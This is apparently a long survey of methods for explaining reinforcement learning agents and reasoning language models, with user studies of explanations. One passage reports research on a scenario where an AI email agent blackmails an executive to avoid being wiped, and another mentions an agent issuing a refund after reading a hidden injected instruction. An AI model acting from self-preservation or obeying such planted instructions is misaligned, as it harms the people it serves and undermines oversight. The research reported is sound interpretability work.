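Rietz and colleagues assume that an optimal robot should have no clear preference at the starting position, but the two options may not be exactly equal. If the obstacle is on the way to the left-hand target, a robot that goes left first has to pass it twice, while one that goes right first passes it only once. The robot's slight preference for east may therefore be justified.

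They address this by giving the agent explicit subgoals. A higher-level network picks one of 121 points in the arena, and a lower-level network has up to ten moves to reach it. The lower-level network again has separate navigation and obstacle values, which the system shows to the user along with the current subgoal.

The robot can then say, "I am going south because there is an obstacle between me and the point I am heading for." Rietz and colleagues left the robot in the same place and changed only the subgoal. South had the highest value when the subgoal was on the far side of the obstacle, because it avoided the obstacle, but east was best when the subgoal was on the right. Moving east puts the robot in the same spot in both cases, but the obstacle component for that move was ten times greater in the first case because of what the robot would do afterwards.

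A subgoal explains the robot's direction, but not why the robot chose that point. If two subgoals are equally good, the choice between them poses the same problem as the choice between equally good actions. The higher-level network in this experiment has a single reward, so reward components can't explain its choice. Ten moves also cover at most 2.5 metres, so the subgoal doesn't necessarily reveal which target the robot will visit first.

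The values kept changing drastically long after the robot had reached a success rate of nearly 100%. Rietz and colleagues designed the hierarchy by hand and didn't test it on people. The approach also requires an agent that really uses subgoals. If a developer works out a plausible subgoal after the fact, the robot's actions may stop fitting it two steps later.

In some tasks, a simpler solution is to make the actions larger. A robot arm that moves left might be reaching for any of several objects on that side. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replace such movements with complete actions, such as grasping at a particular point in the camera image, so that each action has an obvious purpose. Their system splits each action's value by properties of the object, such as colour and shape, and fills in a sentence like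 "The purple cube was chosen over the orange one because of its colour." If there are two identical purple cubes, every difference is zero, and the system again has to explain how it broke a tie.

### Comparing whole routes

A user who asks "Why not left?" may be thinking of a whole route, while the system changes only the first step. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, encountered this problem with COViz, which shows, side by side, two seven-step simulations of a car on a motorway. In one, the agent takes its preferred action. In the other, it has to take its second choice once and then follows its own policy again.

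Amitai and colleagues first tried showing states where the Q-values of the actions were far apart. In those states, the agent had such a strong incentive to undo the forced action that the two futures looked almost identical. They therefore suggest forcing a whole sequence of actions in future versions.

The same thing happens on the empty grid. If an agent that prefers going right is forced down once, it then goes right along the second row instead of the first. A user who had in mind "all the way down, then across" would see almost the same route twice. To show that user's route, the system has to force nine moves down.

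For their main study, Amitai and colleagues ranked states by how much the value of the final state differed between the two futures. This ranking will miss ties between routes. In the six rooms, the left-hand and right-hand routes lead through different doors and rooms, but the robot's state has the same value on both at every step. The two futures would therefore rank last, even though they would look completely different.

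Van der Waa and colleagues' method can handle longer alternatives. It simulates the user's suggestion and describes how the consequences differ. To do this, it adds a bonus to the Q-values of the suggested actions, and the bonus fades with distance from the current state until the agent is following its own policy again. When actions are tied, however, the printed formula may not produce an alternative, because it makes the bonus proportional to the difference in immediate reward between the suggested action and the agent's own. Going through either door of room 0 earns no immediate reward, so the bonus would be zero and the robot would go right again. A small fixed bonus would send it left.

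With a proper alternative route, the robot can say, "Your route goes past the loading bay and mine goes past the offices. Both take three moves." Saulières describes a related method by Alabdulkarim and Riedl, which trains a predictor for each type of reward and uses the predictors to compare the user's sequence with the agent's. These comparisons aren't useful when the routes differ only in ways the user doesn't care about, such as room numbers.

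If the policy is small, it may be better to show all of it. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports that people generally preferred a complete description of a policy to a contrastive one when the complete description was the same length or shorter. The policy of the robot in room 0 fits into one sentence: "I go right first, then take whichever door doesn't lead off the floor."

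### When two policies disagree

A company that trains two robots for the same building may find that one always goes left and the other always goes right. It would be natural to say that they have different preferences, but they may simply have broken the tie differently. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a test. When two policies choose different actions in a state, the disagreement reflects a difference in preference only if it meets three conditions:

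1. Both policies strongly favour their own action. The method converts each policy's Q-values to softmax probabilities, takes the highest probability for each policy, and requires the average of the two to exceed 0.8.
2. Both policies consider the state about equally good, with values that differ by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. After each policy has followed its own course for ten steps, they consider their results about equally good, again to within 0.1.

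The second and third conditions are meant to exclude cases where one policy is more capable than the other. The first excludes ties. A policy with two equally good actions can't give either a probability above 0.5, so the average can't exceed 0.75.

Gajcin and colleagues tested this on a car that has to merge into a lane where another car is already driving. One policy put most weight on safety and merged behind the other car. They compared it with policies that put more or less weight on making progress. They also compared pairs of policies they had trained on the same reward.

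| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the safe policy | Of these, preference-based | Disagreements between policies with the same reward | Of these, preference-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 | 2,910 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 | 1,843 | 0 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 | 2,000 | 0 |

The policy with a weight of 1 also merged behind the other car, and those with higher weights merged in front, so the test separated the two strategies correctly. Policies with the same reward disagreed about two or three times per run, and the test never classified these disagreements as differences in preference. Gajcin and colleagues don't report which condition excluded them, so we can't tell how many were ties.

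Two of the totals are exactly 2,000 for 1,000 runs, which suggests that the runs were nearly identical and that the thousands of disagreements come from a few situations.

Like RACCER's fidelity score, the first condition depends on the scale of the rewards. Merging successfully earns 1,000 points, but with five actions, a lead of about 2.8 points over all the others is enough for a probability of 0.8, so a near-tie could pass as a strong preference. In the six rooms, where rewards are at most 1, even the obvious choice in room 3 would fail the test. Anyone who uses the test should first check it in states where the right answer is obvious.

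When a disagreement passes, the method looks for features that differ significantly between the two policies' results. The published explanation lists five variables, such as position and speed, and whether each is smaller or larger. A person would say more simply that one policy stays slower and further back than the other. The two robots in room 0 differ in their habits but not in their preferences.

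### Explaining only the decisions that matter

The robot can also skip explaining why it chose the first door. If someone asks about the whole run, it could say, "It didn't matter which door I took first. After that, I had to avoid the exits." To do this automatically, a system needs to identify which decisions mattered.

One common measure is the difference between the best and worst Q-values in a state. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use it to choose scenes from a motorway simulator that summarise an agent's behaviour, then show the value of each reward component in those scenes. They trained the components with HRA, so the values may have the fault that Juozapaitis and colleagues found. Another measure is the difference between the best and second-best Q-values. The table compares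 the two measures, including in the room with two equally good doors and a third leading to a stairwell.

| State | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|
| Room 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Room 1 or 2 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| Room 3 or 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Room with a stairwell | 1.9 | 0 |

The first measure correctly ranks room 0 last. It also selects the room with the stairwell, although two of the doors there tie. The second measure gives that room a zero. It also makes the exits look unimportant, because the robot would have lost little by staying put in rooms 1 to 4. It is therefore better to select states by the first measure and then explain which action the robot avoided. The robot can accurately say "I kept away from the stairwell", but not "I chose the left door because this was an important decision", since another door was equally good.

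Some methods treat a state as critical when the policy puts most of its probability on one action. As Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) note in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, earlier work applied this measure to agents trained to keep their action probabilities spread out. Such an agent would give two equally good doors about the same probability. An agent trained without this incentive may go right 99% of the time even though neither door is better, and room 0 would then look like a critical decision.

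Frost and colleagues worry mainly that critical states come from the agent's usual runs. If an agent always starts in the same room, its critical states reveal little about what it would do if it started in another. They use a separate exploring policy to take the agent somewhere unfamiliar, then return control to the agent and show what happens. If a robot always goes right, we need to test it this way before we can say that the first door didn't matter. Its ordinary runs never pass through rooms 1 and 3, so they contain no evidence that it would avoid the exits there.

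Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, choose which decisions to explain without using action gaps. Their agent combines a neural network with a small memory, which stores states that the network evaluates inaccurately. The agent estimates the value of each state as a weighted average of the network's estimate and that of the most similar memory, with more weight on the memory the closer it matches the state. After training, the agent does one test run. The explanation is a list of the memories that had a weight above 0.5 in that run, with the action the agent took each time.

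In two grid worlds with squares to avoid, the lists contained the main turns and left out most of the moves in between. In a task where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the lists showed when to accelerate and in which direction. Blakeman and Mareschal also gave the lists to new agents, which learned the grid worlds in about 250 episodes. Lists from half-trained agents also sped up learning but often led to worse final performance.

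These results show that the lists contain useful information, but not that every decision on them mattered. Randomly selected memories from the same test run worked almost as well in the grid worlds, but much worse in the car task. More importantly, the choice of action may not matter in a state that is hard to evaluate. The network might evaluate room 0 inaccurately even though both doors are equally good. "Go right in room 0" could then appear on the list, and every new robot that learned from it would start with the same arbitrary habit. Comparing the actions' values before adding a decision to the list would prevent this.

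Selecting decisions one at a time fails when no single decision matters. On the empty grid with a limit of 30 moves, a direct run would have no critical decisions to list. The robot's explanation should then be that no single move mattered, as long as it kept heading for the corner.

### Choosing an answer

More than one row of this table may apply. The earlier rows give the user more specific information, so it makes sense to start at the top.

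| Situation | What the robot could say | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| One action is clearly more likely to succeed | "Right has an 87% chance of reaching the table and left has 5%." | The gap is large enough to matter and doesn't come from the estimates |
| Both succeed, but one costs more | "Waiting would also have worked, but I would have arrived a step later." | The user cares about the cost |
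| The totals tie, but the components differ | "Left is faster and right is safer. Which do you prefer?" | The components describe the policy that the robot really follows |
| The agent is pursuing a subgoal | "I am heading for the point on the right." | The subgoal controls the robot's behaviour, and no other subgoal was equally good |
| The user has a different route in mind | "Your route goes past the loading bay and takes just as long." | The simulation follows the user's route for more than one step |
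| Two policies choose differently | "The other car merges in front, and I merge behind." | Both policies strongly favour their own action and do about equally well |
| The user asks about the whole run | "The first door didn't matter, but after that I had to avoid the exits." | The robot can also handle the route it didn't take |
| Everything that the user cares about ties | "I took the right door because it comes first in my list. Even if I had gone left, I would have reached the table." | A test has confirmed the tie, and the stated rule matches the program |
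| The tests are undecided | "I don't know whether going left would have been worse." | More rollouts would take too long |

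## Language models that reason step by step

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, text in which they reason towards an answer before giving it. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, so the models are policies too. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word) or, for explanation, the next sentence.

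Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, apply the usual definitions to this policy. Let *V*(*s*) be the chance of a correct answer when the model continues from the text *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the chance after it adds the sentence *a*. The *advantage* of the sentence is then

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

There is no discounting, so the Q-value here is simply a success probability.

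A language model can reach the same answer through an enormous number of different texts. If each sentence of a 20-sentence solution had just two possible wordings, there would be more than a million versions, before counting different methods. Asking whether the answer would have changed without a particular sentence therefore often reveals little about that sentence's role, because the model could have reached the same answer another way.

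### Replacing a sentence and continuing

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the effect of a sentence $S_i$ as follows:

1. Cut the text just before $S_i$ and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each rollout begins with a newly sampled sentence $T_i$.
2. Cut the text just after $S_i$ and do the same, so that the original sentence stays in place.
3. From the first set, discard the rollouts in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$.
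4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

In symbols, the *counterfactual importance* of the sentence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

where $A'_{S_i}$ is the answer after a replacement and $A_{S_i}$ the answer with the original sentence. The KL divergence has no sign, so it doesn't reveal whether the sentence helped.

For step 3, a separate network turns each sentence into a list of 384 numbers. Two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their lists is below 0.8, the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements in the data.

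Bogdan and colleagues used R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a fairly small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions average 144 sentences, so 100 rollouts per sentence comes to about 290,000 rollouts. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects than those that recalled facts or did calculations. A second model, R1-Distill Llama-8B, showed a similar pattern.

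In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. Sentence 13 of its reasoning introduces a plan to convert the number to decimal, and the model's chance of getting 19 then rises sharply.

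An older test, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, misses this turning point because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. Stopping the model early is better suited to finding out how much of a finished solution the model could have left out, which is the question in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026).

### An essential step with no measured effect

Suppose a model can solve this problem only by noticing the leading zero. It gets 19 in 95% of the runs where it mentions the zero, and in 10% of the runs where it doesn't. The idea is therefore worth 85 percentage points, which we can call *G*. Let *p* be the chance that the model mentions the zero at this point in the text, and *r* the chance that it does so later if it writes something else now. If the idea helps equally whenever it appears, the advantage of the sentence is

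$$A=(1-p)(1-r)\,G$$

The factor 1 − *p* appears because most replacements repeat the idea when *p* is high. Discarding similar replacements removes this factor but not 1 − *r*. Removing both requires keeping only rollouts in which the idea never appears. The table shows how much of the 85 points remains when *p* is 80%.

| Rollouts compared with the original | Effect if the idea returns 90% of the time | Rollouts left out of 100 | Effect if the idea always returns | Rollouts left out of 100 |
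|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.7 points | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Those with a different sentence at this point | 8.5 points | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Those in which the idea never appears | 85 points | 2 | Can't be measured | 0 |

In the last two columns, every run uses the idea and would probably fail without it, but the measured effect is exactly zero. More rollouts wouldn't help, because the leading zero would come up in all of them. When the idea returns 90% of the time, the full effect is measurable in principle, but two rollouts in a hundred are far too few to show it.

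A second way to reach the answer has the same result for a different reason. If the model always converts the number to decimal when it doesn't use the leading zero, and this works just as well, then *G* itself is zero. The model used the leading zero in this run, but it would have got 19 without it.

### Measuring whether the idea comes back

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address the first of these problems by counting how many times removed content returns. They resample from the position of the removed sentence and look for its closest match in the new text. If the match is similar enough, they resample from there, and they repeat this until no match is similar enough or they reach a set limit. The number of times the content returns is its *resilience*. In the example, with a 90% chance of return each time, the average resilience would be 9 if there were no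 limit.

They then calculate *counterfactual++ importance*, which uses only rollouts where nothing similar appears from position *i* onwards:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid \forall j\ge i:\;T_j\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Macar and colleagues applied this method to a scenario in which an AI system managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to wipe the system and is having an affair. They tested whether statements like "My primary goal is survival" led to blackmail, using 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail from each of four models and running 100 rollouts per sentence.

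All types of sentence had fairly similar effects under the original measure, but planning sentences stood out under the new one. Statements about survival had effects of only 0.001 to 0.003 under the new measure, which would be a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points if blackmail and no blackmail were equally likely. They also had the lowest resilience, disappearing after one to four rounds. They still came back 50% to 80% of the time, if the chance of return was the same in every round.

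Effects this small are hard to measure. Two sets of 100 rollouts, each rollout with a 50% chance of blackmail, would differ by about 0.01 on average through luck alone. The published figures therefore probably depend on pooling many rollouts, or on a model that nearly always made the same choice. Macar and colleagues call their result suggestive and don't claim to have settled whether the models act out of self-preservation.

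Both measures depend on the similarity filter, which can make mistakes in either direction. It may count "The answer is 19" and "The answer is 20" as similar, and two descriptions of the same calculation as different. Because the threshold is the median, about half of all replacements count as different, even if a model mostly rephrases itself. Reading a sample of the pairs before trusting the results would be sensible.

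Another weakness of Counterfactual++ importance is that rollouts that never mention an idea may be unusual in other ways. For example, a short solution is less likely to mention the leading zero, and it may be short because the problem was easy for the model. Some of the measured effect would then come from those other differences and not from the missing idea.

In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that inserting handwritten doubts or ethical concerns into the text had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with the same meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. This advantage may not hold everywhere. In mathematics, the model ignored 32% of its own sentences in the text that followed, but only 9% of the handwritten ones.

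### Reading a near-zero effect

A near-zero effect means that replacing the sentence with a different one would hardly have changed the final answer, given how the model usually continues. It doesn't mean that the model ignored the sentence. Macar and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants and writes "Therefore, the answer is no." After that sentence, the final decision is "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

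Several situations look the same if one sees only the final number:

| Possible reason for a near-zero effect | What to check |
|---|---|
| The model restates the idea later | How often similar content returns |
| The model gets the answer another way | The method used in rollouts without the idea |
| The answer was already settled | Whether nearly all rollouts agreed before the sentence |
| There were too few different replacements | The number left after filtering |
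| The sentence did nothing | All of the above, then whether removing it changes what the model writes next |

Answers settle early more often as models improve, just as the gap between the doors of room 0 closed with training. Du and colleagues studied small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, with 50 rollouts at each step. They counted a response as likely to succeed throughout if its estimated chance of a correct answer was clearly above 50% at every step. Switching on the smallest model's longer "thinking" mode raised the share of such responses from 24% to 61%. With that mode off, only about 2% of the model's steps changed the chance of reaching its final answer by more than ten percentage points.

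Readers can't easily pick out the important steps. In one geometry solution, the model writes "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which has no effect. Later it writes "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the chance of reaching its final answer rises from 52% to 94%. When Du and colleagues asked language models to find the important steps, the models did better than chance but far worse than the best score possible given the noise in the rollouts.

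Deleting a sentence and leaving the rest of the text in place takes much less compute than resampling, but it has a similar many-routes problem. A model can often reach the same answer without any one sentence, even when it needs the reasoning as a whole. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tried this on 16 models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of a set of school mathematics problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could reason first. Yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time.

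For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure on the same problems was 88%. Basu and Chakraborty consider whether several independent routes to the answer could explain low figures, and reject this explanation for the most extreme cases. They argue that a model whose answer changes after 0.1% of deletions would need at least 1,000 routes. But two are enough, because if a text contains two complete arguments that share no sentences, deleting any one sentence leaves at least one argument intact, and the answer need not change.

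*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also reports this redundancy. Changing one step at a time revealed little, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. Removing several steps together is more informative. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026), removing 46% of the steps preserved the answer 88% of the time. On hard problems, only 34% of the steps could be removed, and doing so preserved the answer 69% of the time.

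Small effects can also add up without any one sentence standing out. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 reasoning texts that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint and let the model continue from longer and longer pieces of each text. The share of rollouts giving the wrong answer usually rose gradually, so testing one sentence at a time could easily have missed the hint's influence.

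Resampling may be unnecessary for finding out how the sentences in one particular text depend on each other. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes AttriCoT, a method that deletes each sentence in turn and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the sentences that follow. For a 144-sentence text, this takes roughly 150 passes through the model, compared with 14,400 rollouts for resampling. In the example, AttriCoT could show that a later calculation depended on noticing the leading zero, but not whether the model would have reached 19 without noticing it.

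### Agents that use tools

A language-model agent also searches the web, runs programs or sends messages, so its actions affect more than its own text. When it fails, the developer usually wants to know which step to fix. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose three small corrections to each step of a failed run. They count a step as responsible for the failure if at least one correction makes the run succeed.

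The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (43%), but Bonagiri and colleagues ran the corrected versions only for programming tasks. For the other three sets of tasks, which account for 354 of the repairs, they relied on predicted outcomes. A successful correction also doesn't prove that the agent made its mistake at that step. Correcting any one of several steps may prevent the failure, as with the eight moves that led into the pit, and a correction to a late step could simply supply the right answer.

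In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) resamples an agent's own decisions to find which one caused an outcome. Suppose a customer-service agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction, decides to give a refund and then issues it. Resampling an early, harmless step also makes the agent decide about the refund again. It may decide differently this time, so the early step can wrongly appear to have caused the refund. Shah therefore blames the last step at which resampling still makes a clear difference to the outcome.

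This rule gives odd results when two steps share responsibility. If the failure needed two mistakes, it identifies only the second. If either mistake would have been enough, it identifies the first, because correcting the second alone would not have prevented the failure. For such cases, Shah also calculates *Shapley values*, which average a step's contribution over different combinations of fixed and resampled steps. In an artificial example that needed two equally important mistakes, the method gave them values of 0.44 and 0.45. All of Shah's tests with known answers use artificial examples.

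Removing an option can have little effect if the agent finds a substitute. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of ten documents from a search agent's results and replays the run from there. If another document contains the same fact, the deletion may not matter, even though the agent relied on the deleted document in the original run.

In other cases the original and changed runs soon have little in common. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's first choice and found that the two runs made the same choice only 22% to 28% of the time over the next three steps. Comparing such runs step by step makes little sense, but one can still compare their outcomes.

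An agent's actions also need a description that keeps its meaning when the situation changes. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine a text game in which the agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. They ask what the agent would have done if it had met a lion and option 2 had been to face the animal. A method that works on the literal text makes option 2 more likely, because the agent chose it before. Pona and colleagues instead classify hiding as cautious and make the cautious options more likely.

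They also had GPT-2-XL complete 250 short biographies, then altered the model to write about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the literal method and in 4% with theirs. The lower rate is partly built in, because their method uses the original profession to choose the new text.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes what a model would usually do after a change from what it would have done in this particular run. Resampling shows only the first, because each rollout uses new random numbers. To generate the second, the paper's method infers random numbers that could have produced the original text and reuses them after the change. Once the two texts differ in length, the same random number can be used for different choices in each, as can also happen in paired rollouts that share chance events.

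## Testing explanations on people

An accurate explanation can still give people the wrong idea of a policy, and they may like it anyway. User studies therefore need to measure understanding separately from liking. In the studies below, the two measures often gave different results.

### Eight answers from a robot

Cruz and colleagues recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and analysed the answers of 183. They excluded the rest because they finished a twelve-minute survey in under five minutes. The participants saw robots in four scenarios: the grid world (presented as an island), a navigation task like the six rooms, the sorting arm, and a video of a real Nao humanoid robot doing the navigation task.

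In each scenario, the robot explained two actions, one with a standalone explanation that gave a number only for the chosen action, and the other with an action contrast. The participant saw either Q-values or success probabilities, chosen at random, and then rated the explanation's usefulness from 0 to 10. The table shows the average ratings from the 84 people who put their machine learning expertise at 0 to 2 out of 10, and the 22 who put it at 8 to 10.

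| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value, standalone | 1.38 | 7.41 |
| Q-value, contrast | 2.50 | 7.26 |
| Success probability, standalone | 7.25 | 8.58 |
| Success probability, contrast | 7.88 | 8.15 |

Overall, non-experts gave Q-values 1.94 and success probabilities 7.56, a difference too large to doubt. Experts gave them 7.33 and 8.36.

The evidence that non-experts prefer contrasts is much weaker. The difference for success probabilities is only 0.63 points, and the two kinds of explanation were about different actions. The chosen action's success probability averaged 83% in the contrasts and 78% in the standalone explanations, so participants may have rated the contrasts higher because the chosen actions were more likely to succeed. The published significance tests don't establish a preference, because they compare each explanation's ratings with the midpoint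 of the scale, 5, rather than with the other explanations' ratings. Experts rated standalone explanations higher, but by less than half a point.

The same tests allow a rough check of what people responded to. A higher t-score means the ratings were further above the midpoint, relative to how much they varied.

| Contrast | Chosen action | Alternative | Gap | t-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one move from the table | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 24.8 |
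| Nao robot, starting position | 95.8% | 89.7% | 6.1 points | 24.4 |
| Island | 73.6% | 0% | 73.6 points | 14.8 |
| Sorting arm | 60.8% | 38.4% | 22.4 points | 4.8 |

The t-scores follow the chosen action's chance of success and have little to do with the gap, even though the gap is supposed to make a contrast informative. Four explanations from different tasks are weak evidence, however.

### The Nao robot's answer

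The Nao robot went left from its starting position. Asked why it didn't go right, it answered that going right had an 89.7% probability of reaching the table, while going left had 95.8%. In a simulated version of the task earlier in the survey, the robot had gone right from its starting position and given the same 89.7% as its reason, so the survey used one figure to explain opposite choices.

In the original six-room task by Cruz and colleagues, the two routes are mirror images. If the same is true of the Nao robot's floor, the six-point gap is an artefact. We can't be certain, because the questionnaire paper calls its navigation task only "similar" to the earlier one, adds a fourth action and doesn't mention symmetry. But it reports the 95.8% and the Q-value of 0.744 for moving left, whereas the earlier paper reported the same two numbers for moving right in its demonstration with a real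 robot.

One of the percentages also seems to be wrong. The robot's Q-values were 0.621 for right and 0.744 for left. With a final reward of 1 and no random moves, the introspection-based formula gives

$$\tfrac12\log_{10}0.621+1\approx0.897,\qquad \tfrac12\log_{10}0.744+1\approx0.936$$

The first result matches the published 89.7%, but the second is 93.6%, which would reduce the gap to 3.9 points. Averaging over several robots is unlikely to explain the difference, because even a perfect robot's Q-value of 0.81 in the six-room task converts to only 95.4%. No correct Q-value from room 0 could produce a figure as high as 95.8%.

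Participants had no way to notice any of this. Judging by the t-scores, they liked this answer about as much as the one that contrasted certain success with certain failure. As Cruz and colleagues acknowledge, the participants only watched the tasks and never did them, so a misleading explanation couldn't harm them.

### What people could do with the explanations

Several studies of counterfactual states and semifactuals gave participants a test as well as a satisfaction survey.

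| Comparison | People analysed | Understanding | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL against no explanation | 23 and 30 | 1.65 against 0.8 points out of 3 | No higher, and probably lower |
| RACCER against GANterfactual-RL | 63 and 58 | 76.19% against 70.94% of actions predicted | Higher on three measures, no clear difference on three others |
| SGRL-Advance, SGRL-Rewind and S-GEN | 90 recruited, in three groups | 77.58%, 75.00% and 68.62% of actions predicted, no significant difference | No significant difference |
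| Reverse world model against no explanation | 37 and 33 | Higher | Higher |

In the first study, Huber and colleagues showed people five states from each of three Pac-Man agents. Participants had to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, such as ghosts or power pills, and got a point for each agent they understood. A third group, of 28 people, saw counterfactuals from Olson and colleagues' method and averaged 1.18 points.

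The advantage over no explanation is large, but part of it may come from which participants were excluded. Each group started with 30 people. Huber and colleagues excluded anyone who never looked at a counterfactual, which could only remove people from the groups given counterfactuals. The GANterfactual-RL group lost seven people and the group without explanations lost none, so the GANterfactual-RL group may have ended up with more attentive participants.

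Better understanding didn't lead to better decisions. When participants chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score points or to survive, no group did significantly better than another. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing well also takes knowledge of the game. People often assume that the agent that survives longest will score the most, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts.

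The people who saw GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals learned the most, but they were probably less satisfied than those who got no explanation. Huber and colleagues tested whether they were more satisfied and got a p-value of 0.996. A test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.004. Some complained about visual flaws in the generated images.

Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people to test RACCER and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. Participants studied two agents in the dragon game, one that avoids heavily penalized chopping and one that tries to finish quickly. They saw ten states with counterfactuals for each agent, then predicted its action in ten new states without help. RACCER's advantage over the other method was statistically significant (p = 0.0185) but amounted to about one more correct answer in 20. Since all participants saw counterfactuals, the study can't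 show whether either method is better than no explanation.

When asked which agent they would use to save money or time, participants chose correctly 53.17% of the time with RACCER's explanations and 58.62% with GANterfactual-RL's, compared with 50% for random guessing. They still rated RACCER's explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and complete, though not as more trustworthy, reliable or actionable.

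Gajcin and colleagues used a similar design for semifactuals, with nine examples before the test. According to Gajcin's thesis, this study left out the choice between agents because people had found it so hard. The two new algorithms scored six and nine percentage points higher than S-GEN, but the comparison is inconclusive because each group had only about 30 people. This study also had no group without explanations.

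The reverse world model is the one case where people clearly both understood more and liked the explanation more. Singh and colleagues showed everyone a video and four snapshots of an agent failing to make coffee, and showed one group an extra image of what the agent had expected to see. Participants then described what had gone wrong by picking one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. People who saw the extra images also reported more trust and less mental effort. Every failure had a single cause, so there was always a definite answer.

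Ties were probably rare in the Pac-Man and dragon studies too. All three studies chose states using versions of HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects an agent's most important decisions. For the RACCER study, Gajcin and Dusparic had to modify the algorithm because it kept selecting states in which the agent should shoot. Such states are good for teaching people what an agent prioritizes, but they would seldom include a robot in room 0. If a selected state did have a tie, a participant who predicted the equally good action that the agent didn't take would have lost the point.

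### Feeling that one understands

People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four goals, one of which was to lose lives as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to work out each agent's goal from one of four kinds of explanation, none of them counterfactual. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

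| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the pixels that most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

People did better than guessing for every goal only when they saw the videos. The forecasts helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose lives, because its rewards were negative. The videos helped less when two goals led to similar behaviour, as when people mistook an agent that eats dots for one that hunts ghosts.

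Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy. When the explanation described the next action, participants were right less often the more confident they were. The ACTER study found a milder mismatch, in which seeing complete repairs raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

People may be satisfied with an explanation that has no useful content. *Placebic* explanations have the form of a reason but give the listener nothing to act on. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports no significant difference in satisfaction between placebic explanations and ones that people could act on. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), an artificial expert taught people about Social Security, and their satisfaction correlated only weakly with their test scores. Test scores distinguished useful explanations from placebic ones, though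 people were satisfied with both.

An action contrast at a tie is very close to a placebic explanation. "Left has 95.8% and right has 89.7%" sounds relevant and precise, but if the doors are equally good, the listener learns nothing true about the choice. A satisfaction survey is therefore the wrong way to test such an explanation.

### A test for tasks with many routes

A better test would include true ties and ask about the action that the robot didn't take. The six rooms provide most of the necessary questions:

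| Situation | Would the alternative also have worked? | What the question tests |
|---|---|---|
| Room 0, the other door | Yes, equally well | Recognising a tie |
| Room 0, waiting once | Yes, one move later | Telling a delay from a failure |
| Room 1, the exit | No | Recognising a real difference |
| Room 0, for a robot that acts at random on the other route | Usually not | Telling the robot's ability from the layout of the building |

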